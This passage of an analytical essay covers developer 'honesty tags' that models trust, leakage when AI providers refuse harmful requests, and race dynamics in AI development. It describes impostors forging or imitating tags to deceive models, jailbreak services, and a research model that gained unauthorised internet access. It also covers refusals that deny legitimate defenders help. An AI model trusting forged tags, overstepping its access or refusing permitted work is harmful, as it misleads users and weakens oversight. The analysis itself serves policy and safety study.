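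As an invented example, suppose 1,000 users try this. Without a tag policy, the model believes 20% of them. With the policy, all of them forge the tag, but the filter removes it from 99% of their messages. The model believes 95% of tagged claims. It believes only 5% of untagged ones, because it has learned that the developer would have used the tag.

| | Attempts | Chance that the model believes the claim | Successful deceptions |
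|---|---|---|---|
| No tag policy | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Tag policy, filter removes the tag | 990 | 5% | 49.5 |
| Tag policy, forged tag gets through | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |

The developer's honesty raises the chance of success from 20% to 95% for an impostor who gets past the filter. But the total number of deceptions falls from 200 to 59, and would exceed 200 only if the filter missed more than one forged tag in six. Lies with a forged tag may be more harmful than others, since the tag is meant for important matters, but each would have to do about 16 times as much harm as an untagged lie to cancel the benefit.

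Nearly all the improvement comes from the model accepting fewer untagged claims. If it still accepted 20% of them, about 208 deceptions would succeed, slightly more than without the policy. Training therefore has to teach the model to ignore a missing tag in an ordinary conversation but to count it heavily against someone who claims to speak for the developer.

Forethought suggests stating in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, that users cannot use the tag. Models may need to be told this. In some quick, informal experiments, Finnveden found that Claude did not consistently understand who could change its system prompt, though current models may do better.

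Greater suspicion would also hinder outside researchers, whose experiments sometimes depend on a model believing that a message comes from its developer. Finnveden and Forethought both propose giving trusted researchers special access.

The 95% figure also depends on how often the developer uses the tag. If ten forged tags get through, believing 95% of tagged statements is justified only if the developer sends about 190 genuine ones. If it sends ten, half of all tagged statements are false. A developer that uses the tag as rarely as Forethought recommends therefore needs a filter that lets very few forgeries through.

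Growing public suspicion limits how many banknote forgers can profit, but a deployed model may not become more suspicious. It will generally trust the tag as much as its training taught it to until the developer retrains it or changes its instructions. Anyone who finds a way past the filter can repeat the trick and tell others until the company notices.

### Near-copies and secret tags

An impostor who can't send the real tag can try a lookalike. Reversed tank turrets caused this kind of confusion at Khafji, and even the white flag can be ambiguous. Buchan notes that French and Belgian military manuals accept it as a sign of surrender, while the United States doesn't consider waving one enough. States agree more widely that laying down weapons and raising one's hands signal surrender.

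Forethought proposes training the model on near-copies and having the filter remove them too. MAGMA also promises not to exploit a model that has mistaken another string for the tag. Neither measure stops a user from inventing a completely different string and persuading the model that the developer uses it. Finnveden accepts that a filter can't prevent this and would train models to trust only the original tag. Developers would have to measure how often a trained model is still fooled, and Forethought suggests that they publish these results with each model.

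Keeping the tag secret would make it harder to copy. But if the developer publishes it, people will discuss it online, and later models can learn from those discussions that the promise is real. Finnveden favours publishing, since the filter should stop users who know the tag from using it. Forethought leaves the choice open.

In a footnote, Forethought describes a compromise in which the developer keeps the tag secret but publishes its hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the tag but practically impossible to reverse. A model shown the tag could then check it against the published hash. But models can't easily calculate a hash without an outside tool, and the developer could make that tool return a false answer.

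### Why digital signatures don't settle it

A digital signature looks like a better solution. The developer would sign each promise with a private key, and the model would check the signature with a public key it had learned in training. An outsider who knew everything else about the system still couldn't forge a promise without the private key.

Finnveden doubts that this would help, because he knows of no way for a language model to check a signature within a single forward pass, the calculation that produces each token of its output. The model would have to rely on outside software, and someone would have to guarantee that nobody had tampered with it. Finnveden guesses that this is about as hard as guaranteeing that the filter works. He does not rule out that someone will find a way around the problem.

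The online discussion *Can AIs be shown their messages aren't tampered with* notes that a model also can't be sure that nobody has tampered with its hardware or weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). One suggestion is to timestamp messages with a record like Bitcoin's, which would take enormous computing power to fake. But a model would have to check the record over many steps of written reasoning, and an attacker who controlled the system could alter that reasoning.

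Signatures could still help the company's own servers decide which messages may carry the tag. Like a filter, this would protect the model from outsiders but not from a dishonest developer who controls the servers.

### Models that anyone can run

Filtering requires control over what reaches the model. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy and type the tag into it. Selling access to fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further, causes a similar problem. Finnveden expects that customers could probably train away the developer's protections, though the developer could monitor those customers.

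Forethought says such a developer should discourage misuse and train the model to understand how weak the enforcement is and to expect violations if they are likely. This protects the model from impostors, but the developer then can't use the tag to make it a credible promise.

False tags probably do less damage here than it seems, because someone who holds a model's weights can often remove its refusals by retraining it and so has less need to lie to it. The greater danger is that a developer trains a model to trust the tag completely and then publishes it.

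Developers face a related choice even when they keep the weights private. If a model has to withstand every possible input and the company can't filter out the tag, testers must try false statements that carry the tag. Forethought allows this only if the model has learned not to treat the tag as a sign of truth. Finnveden expects few models to need both credible promises and this kind of testing.

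### Developers who lie under the tag

The developer itself is best placed to deceive a model, because it doesn't need to forge a tag. It could promise payment for a confession, then use the confession to retrain the model and never pay. The more honest other developers have been, the more likely the model is to believe the offer, because models learn from public text about the whole industry. A company with no track record can therefore benefit from its rivals' reputation for honesty.

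The chance of being caught, q, would be low, because a cheated model can't sue and may not remember the offer after the conversation ends. Forethought relies on staff to report violations, on the published quarterly reviews, and on the rule against removing evidence from training data. That rule would let later models learn that the company had cheated. But the compliance officer works for the company under review, and the draft doesn't require an outside audit. Its footnotes mention a stronger option, a contract that would make the developer pay a penalty for each violation.

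Neither Finnveden nor Forethought directly addresses whether one company's lies would damage another's credibility. At Khafji, the false surrender would have harmed other Iraqis who later tried to surrender in earnest. Reports that one developer had broken its word could similarly lead models to distrust other developers, especially since each model's own developer has the same power to deceive it. Even false reports could damage trust, as the turret story did among American soldiers.

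Separate tags would limit the spread of distrust, because a model could judge each company on its own record. Forethought also wants companies to share their tags and filter out one another's, which would stop a user of one company's model from posing as another developer. This filtering would not stop a company from lying to its own models, and honest companies would have little way of finding out unless someone inside that company reported it.

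## Refusals by careful providers and the customers they turn away

A company that keeps accepting harmful requests after its rivals start refusing them can profit from their caution without forging or hiding anything.

### How much of the business moves

Suppose five AI providers each serve 200 customers a month who make harmful requests, and four of the providers begin to refuse. Some of the 800 customers they turn away give up, and others try the fifth provider. The leakage rate is the share of customers or activity that moves to non-compliant actors after compliant ones turn it away. Economists use "leakage" in the same way when a carbon tax in one country drives production to another.

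If the leakage rate is 30%, 240 requests move and the fifth provider serves 440, more than double its earlier business. The total still falls from 1,000 to 440. If the rate is 100%, the fifth provider serves all 1,000 requests, five times its earlier business, and the refusals prevent none of them.

| Providers that refuse | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per remaining provider, 30% leakage | 200 | 215 | 240 | 290 | 440 |
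| Total, 30% leakage | 1,000 | 860 | 720 | 580 | 440 |
| Requests per remaining provider, 100% leakage | 200 | 250 | 333 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total, 100% leakage | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At 30% leakage, refusals reduce total harm but raise both the defector's payoff and the temptation to defect. Each of the first four refusals prevents 140 requests, but a refusal by the fifth and last provider would prevent 440 if customers then had nowhere else to go. That provider would also lose the most business, giving up 440 customers compared with the first provider's 200.

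Counting requests assumes that each does the same harm whichever provider serves it. A careful provider that accepts a bad request may still answer cautiously, ban repeat offenders or report them, while a careless rival may do none of this. If 30% of refused requests move to the rival, each would have to do more than three times as much harm there to cancel the benefit of refusing. If 80% move, 25% more harm would be enough.

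### Price, quality and effort

The leakage rate depends on how good the alternative is, what it costs and how much trouble it is to use. Say that the 800 refused customers value a careful provider's help at anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly. The alternative delivers only a fraction of that value, its quality. A customer who values the help at v moves if

quality × v > price + effort

so the leakage rate is 1 − (price + effort)/(100 × quality).

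| | Quality | Price | Effort | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 20 | 22 | 30% |
| Better product | 0.9 | 20 | 22 | 53% |
| Easier to find and use | 0.6 | 20 | 4 | 60% |
| Free | 0.6 | 0 | 22 | 63% |
| All three changes | 0.9 | 0 | 4 | 96% |

In the starting case, only customers who value the help above 70 move. Refusal mostly stops people who were curious or acting on impulse, while the determined ones carry on. If the harm a customer does is proportional to v, the value they place on the help, the 30% who move had been responsible for 51% of the harm. They can do less with the weaker product, so 31% of the original harm remains. With the better product, 53% of customers move and 70% of the original harm remains. Measuring leakage by the share of customers who move can therefore make refusals look more effective than they are.

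### Markets for unrestricted language models

Language models that don't refuse requests have been on sale for years. *Malla* (2024), a study of language-model services sold to criminals, found prices ranging from a flat $5 to $199 a month. The cheaper services often relied on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an ordinary model past its refusals, while the more expensive ones used retrained models. Some customers who appear to have left a careful provider may therefore still be using a model built to refuse them, through a middleman who jailbreaks it.

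More recently, buyers have had less need for a seller. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for the names of known uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings, which together mentioned 61 models. Twenty advertised applications. In the other twelve, users explained how to run such a model oneself instead of paying for a service.

Someone who runs a free model at home pays no one, and that option limits what underground sellers can charge everyone else. The leakage rate can therefore be high even though no defector earns much from it, which could not happen among the five providers above.

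Thirty-two listings are too few to say much about the size of the trade, especially since sellers don't have to reveal which model a service runs on. Prices and listings show only that a market exists. To measure the leakage rate, researchers would have to follow people after a refusal, or compare the use of unrestricted models before and after a large provider tightened its rules.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

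In late 2025 and early 2026, many users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to sexualise photographs of real people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which spread on X.

That number measures what Grok produced. It does not show whether xAI gained users or revenue, or whether the people involved had first tried a stricter image generator. Much of the demand was probably new, because X users already had photographs and an audience on the same site and only had to add a short instruction. A careless provider can create harmful demand as well as receive demand that stricter providers refused, and the leakage rate does not count the demand it creates.

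Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January 2026 and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). If a company expects a one-in-five chance of the 10% fine, a feature must bring in profit worth more than 2% of its worldwide revenue to justify the risk. X responded by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content with Grok, which puts the penalty on the customer.

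Enforcement has been slow. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October, nine months after opening the Grok investigation, Ofcom was still issuing updates on it. The European Commission is also investigating, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December. A ban helps careful companies because it applies equally to their careless rivals. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce those it has. The payoff expression somewhat supports enforcement, because a fine of 10% of revenue does little to deter companies that think they will never pay it.

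### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A careful supplier checks whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer is legitimate. A customer who fails these checks can try another supplier.

By 2030, the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The first target suggests that fewer suppliers screen both today. Sentinel Bio also wants suppliers and regulators to reveal so little about who screens that a bad actor can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through.

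Keeping secret which suppliers are lax can make a dangerous order much less likely to succeed. Suppose that 80 of 100 suppliers screen orders and that 72 of those recognise a dangerous one. The 8 that miss it and the 20 that don't screen would fill it, so a buyer who chooses at random succeeds 28% of the time and otherwise risks a report to the police. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen succeeds every time. If dangerous buyers had that knowledge, the leakage rate could approach 100% even though four fifths of the industry complies.

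AI has little of this protection, because anyone can try a request on several models in a few minutes. Published tests showing that a model doesn't refuse put pressure on its developer, but they also help people who want such a model find one. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

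#### Making careful suppliers more profitable

US policy on DNA screening relies on rules for customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes rules that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 and that take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a federal standards institute has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

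A supplier that skips screening loses customers with federal grants, which reduces the gain from defecting. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that such conditions on access to the American market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty.

The rules don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. It also cites an acknowledgment in the policy's own preamble that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. Dangerous orders are presumably a tiny fraction of sales, so the temptation to skip screening comes mostly from ordinary business, where a supplier that doesn't screen can be cheaper and quicker for every customer.

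Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap, but neither is law yet. NTI wants a combined version that covers every supplier, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market, which makes commercial sense for a firm that already pays for screening. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that researchers, technologists and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening in a June open letter.

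The federal policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories print DNA without using a commercial supplier. These machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Open-weight models similarly let users bypass AI providers, but their developers have no comparable safeguard because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals.

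### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Leakage is likely to be almost total when a single determined customer has good alternatives. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was such a customer for Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

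In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude's use with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree.

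#### What the designation did

Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk to national security and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in early March and barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems. The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

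A company that refuses a customer normally loses that customer's business, but Anthropic lost other business too. A partner that paid it millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company feared that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The department raised the gain from defecting both by giving work to companies that accepted its terms and by penalising the one that did not.

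#### What the rivals accepted

By 1 May eight companies had agreed to let the department use their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic's model was at first the only one available on those networks, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* reports that Google's agreement permits "any lawful government purpose".

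The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* concludes that any AI company which limits military use will be replaced by one that doesn't. That fairly describes what happened to the contracts, but it is less clear whether the two forbidden uses moved with them, because OpenAI says its agreement forbids them too. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* quotes OpenAI ruling out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI also asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

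The agreement nevertheless allows "all lawful purposes", so the value of these limits depends on how far they go beyond existing law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo. But OpenAI may be better able than Anthropic was to detect a violation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and can update. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions.

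If OpenAI's limits hold, the leakage rate was close to 100% for the business but much lower for the uses Anthropic objected to. If the limits fail, Anthropic's refusal did little more than change which company the department paid.

#### Where the dispute stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but accepted that the department could buy its AI elsewhere. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model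 might shut down during a military operation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November, and the military exclusion remains in force for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

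Anthropic could afford to refuse. The Next Web put the company's value at $900 billion in May, after the designation. A start-up that depended on one government customer would have found it much harder to refuse, and other suppliers have now seen what can happen to a company that does. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

### When refusals fall on defenders

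Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, so a provider often can't tell from a request which one a customer intends. If the provider refuses both, attackers are more likely than defenders to find help elsewhere. Unlike a criminal, a hospital's security team may need permission before it lets an unfamiliar model examine the hospital's systems.

Suppose that 900 defenders and 100 attackers ask a provider for the same kind of help. If the provider refuses everyone, 10% of the defenders and 70% of the attackers find another model. The refusals stop 30 attackers and leave 810 defenders without help, or 27 defenders for each attacker stopped.

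A verified-access programme reduces this harm by lifting some refusals for customers who have shown who they are and what they do. We assume the provider can verify 80% of defenders and mistakenly admits 2% of attackers.

| | No refusals | Refuse everyone | Serve only verified customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders who get help | 900 | 90 | 738 |
| Attackers who get help | 100 | 70 | 71 |

Verification restores most of the defensive work and keeps almost all of the benefit. The provider now turns away between five and six defenders for each attacker it stops. The remaining losses probably fall on people who are hard to verify, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software without an employer to vouch for them. Attackers also have a reason to fake verified status, and the two who get through can use the provider's best model with fewer refusals than unverified customers face.

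Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, is a programme of this kind. It gave selected organisations access to a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing the model outside the company and later extended access to government partners. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency began using Mythos while the government was defending its designation of Anthropic in court.

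A smaller episode in the same case involved biology. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to make the model usable for its work. An agency that large can get such a problem fixed, but a small laboratory might give up.

### How long refusals by the leading developers last

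Refusals and verified access favour defenders only until attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier found a gap of four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two recent ranges overlap, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

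If the six-to-seven-month estimate held for Mythos, an open-weight model nearly as good would have arrived in October or early November 2026. Open models are much cheaper to run and their safeguards are easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, so attackers would find it easy to switch. This case is close to the bottom row of the leakage table.

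Leakage therefore rises with time. Suppose that 30% of refused attackers find help elsewhere at first, and 95% do once an open-weight model catches up after six and a half months. Refusal then keeps about 40% of their requests from being fulfilled over the first year, but only 23% over two years. Even 40% may be too high, because some attackers will get past the refusals with jailbreaks or find a less careful closed provider sooner.

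Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive cyber capabilities out of malicious hands. That looks right for any particular level of capability, but refusal is still useful. Leading developers keep releasing stronger models, and as long as open-weight models lag behind, each release gives verified defenders several months when attackers have only weaker models.

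Defenders still have to use that period well. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM 5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The browser's developers had published the fixes, which showed where the flaws were, but had not yet delivered them to users. A defender who repairs a flaw months before any attacker could have found it may still lose that advantage in the days or weeks before users install the repair.

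## Restraint in a race to develop AI

Safety work takes time, and the leading AI developers are often only a few months apart. If one of them pauses to do more of it, its rivals gain ground without doing anything differently. This benefits them, but whether it also gives them more reason to skip safety work depends on what they are racing for and how much a disaster would harm them.

### The race game

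*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing over many rounds to build a dominant AI system. In each round, a developer works either safely, at a cost c, or unsafely, which is s times faster and has no extra cost. The developers share a benefit b, the income from their current products, in proportion to their speed. If nobody catches unsafe developers, the payoffs for one round are as follows.

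| Developer | Rival | Developer's payoff | If b = 4, s = 1.5 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2.0 |

An unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, so the rival's restraint is worth 0.4 to it. But that restraint is also worth 0.4 to a safe developer, which earns 1.0 instead of 0.6. The gain from defecting is therefore 1.4 whatever the rival does. For any values of b, s and c, it is

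c + b(s − 1)/(2(s + 1))

because the two developers divide a fixed benefit, and whatever share one gains the other loses. In this one-round game, a rival's restraint enriches a defector without making defection more tempting, much as contributions to the flood wall left the incentive to free ride unchanged.

Detection changes this because, in the model, customers abandon the products of an unsafe developer that is caught, and a safe rival then collects the whole benefit. If the chance of exposure is 50% in each round, the gain from defecting is 0.2 against a safe rival and −0.3 against an unsafe one. Monitoring makes defection less attractive in both cases, but defection is now more attractive against a safe rival than against an unsafe one, because staying safe has a high payoff when the rival is likely to get caught.

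### A prize and a risk of disaster

The full model adds a large prize for finishing first, which the developers split if they tie. A developer that cuts corners on safety also risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which it does so.

Suppose the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish. An unsafe developer finishes in two thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 a round to an unsafe winner and 100 to a safe one. The table shows average payoffs per round for developers that always or never cut corners, again assuming that cutting corners goes undetected.

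| | 10% risk of disaster | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe developer's payoff, safe rival | 137.2 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe developer's payoff, unsafe rival | 69.3 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| Safe developer's payoff, safe rival | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Safe developer's payoff, unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gain from defecting, safe rival | 86.2 | 10.0 | −35.8 |
| Gain from defecting, unsafe rival | 68.7 | 30.2 | 7.1 |

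A defector earns about twice as much against a safe rival as against an unsafe one at every level of risk. Yet the rival's restraint increases the gain from defecting only in the left-hand column. At a 60% risk, it cuts that gain by two thirds, because a developer with a safe rival can expect half the prize if it stays safe too and puts that half at risk by defecting, whereas a developer with an unsafe rival has almost nothing to lose. At a 90% risk, defecting is the better choice only if the rival also defects.

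When the prize is very large, a safe rival makes defection more tempting only if the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. Han and colleagues derive the same threshold for the risk below which two developers earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. Between 33% and 78%, both would earn more if both were safe, but unsafe development takes over in simulations where developers imitate whoever is earning more. Above 78%, safe development spreads without regulation. With more than two teams, that last range disappears because a single unsafe team is enough to win the race. These comparisons count only the developers' payoffs, so a regulator who also counted harm to the public would want safe development at some risks below 33%.

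The results for tempting a rival depend on the assumption that when a disaster ruins an unsafe developer, its safe rival doesn't get the prize. If the prize instead went to whichever developer survived, the gain from defecting at a 60% risk would be about −12 against an unsafe rival and still 10 against a safe one. A developer would then do better to be careful while its rival raced, and only the rival's restraint would make racing attractive. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the disaster. A company could take over the market of a rival bankrupted by a scandal, but not if a catastrophe led governments to shut down the whole industry.

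#### Copying the rival's last move

Han and colleagues also consider a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. This can deter defection if the race is so long that the prize hardly matters. At a 55% risk of disaster, an unsafe developer averages 1.08 per round against a rival that always stays safe, slightly more than the 1.00 it would get by staying safe itself. Against a copier, it does well only in the first round, and its average then falls towards 0.90.

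When the prize for winning the race far outweighs the other payoffs, matching an unsafe developer's speed doesn't help a rival that started out safe, because the unsafe developer takes the lead in the first round and the rival never catches up.

### How people played the game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment that put people in this position. The 340 participants completed an online race in which each ran an imaginary company against one other, with the same four payoffs. Safe development moved a company forward one step a round, and unsafe development one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company that got furthest won a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie, but a winner that had chosen unsafe development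 could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had done so, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Participants chose unsafe development about equally often at the two levels, and their choices in an earlier gambling task did not predict how they played. They chose unsafe development somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10%, a condition the researchers added later.

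Fernández Domingos and Han found a clearer pattern when they looked for other explanations. In one analysis, the odds that a participant chose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The link was weaker in another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs. Among participants who had just played safe, the odds were only about a third higher after a rival's unsafe choice, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

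The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development while their rival chose safe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

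People cut corners less often after a rival had played safe, which is evidence against the idea that restraint invites defection. They did so even though the game offered a large reward for exploiting a careful rival. Over nine rounds, two players who always played safe would have earned 59 each. If one of them had chosen unsafe development once, that player could have won the whole prize at a risk of no more than 10%, for expected earnings of at least 99.

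Still, the participants were strangers playing a short game for small sums, and the researchers had not set out to test for this pattern. They also did not assign the rivals' moves at random, so they can't be sure that one player's choice caused the other's. If falling behind does push people to cut corners, then the company that paused is the one most likely to cut them afterward.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

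Anthropic said it dropped its unilateral pause pledge in February 2026 because its competitors had made no such promise. That reason concerns how restraint disadvantages a careful company, rather than how it benefits a careless rival. In the race game, the careful company corresponds to a developer whose payoff is 0.6 if it stays safe against an unsafe rival and 2.0 if it also becomes unsafe. The comparison is imperfect because a company without a pause pledge can still be careful in other ways.

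Amodei still rejects a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

The change drew criticism partly because Anthropic already had competitors with no pause pledge when it made its own, so their existence alone can't explain why the pledge became untenable. Development has since sped up and more money is at stake, which makes competition a more plausible explanation. But it also shows how little pressure the original promise could withstand, even though a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive.

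Other critics reject the underlying reasoning. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where a driver going 90 kilometres an hour needs to stop rather than slow to 50. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants a pause. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so on this view a slowdown needs an international agreement, which the United States could pursue by pausing first.

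### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has paused some of its work despite the race to develop AI. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

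Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors.

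Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed pretraining but did not stop its research, so the eventual training run can presumably use methods its staff developed during the wait.

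The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait in the title is the shortest that Amodei proposes for legislation. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the last model they deployed, which is only slightly worse.

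Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers use it for alignment research. All the delays above are far shorter, and even the 126 days in Gould and Bostock's estimate would be about a third of a year.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company gives up by pausing. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time on later stages of their training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was only a cover for racing ahead. Whistleblowing would catch a lie, but a company could also announce a pause that suited its schedule without lying.

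### What a rival gains from a pause

A pause immediately shrinks a developer's lead, but it doesn't by itself make anyone else faster. Suppose a careful developer is three months from building a dangerously capable model and a careless one is six months away. If the careful developer pauses for six weeks, its lead falls from three months to six weeks. It still builds the first such model, six weeks later than it would have, and the careless developer finishes on the same day as before.

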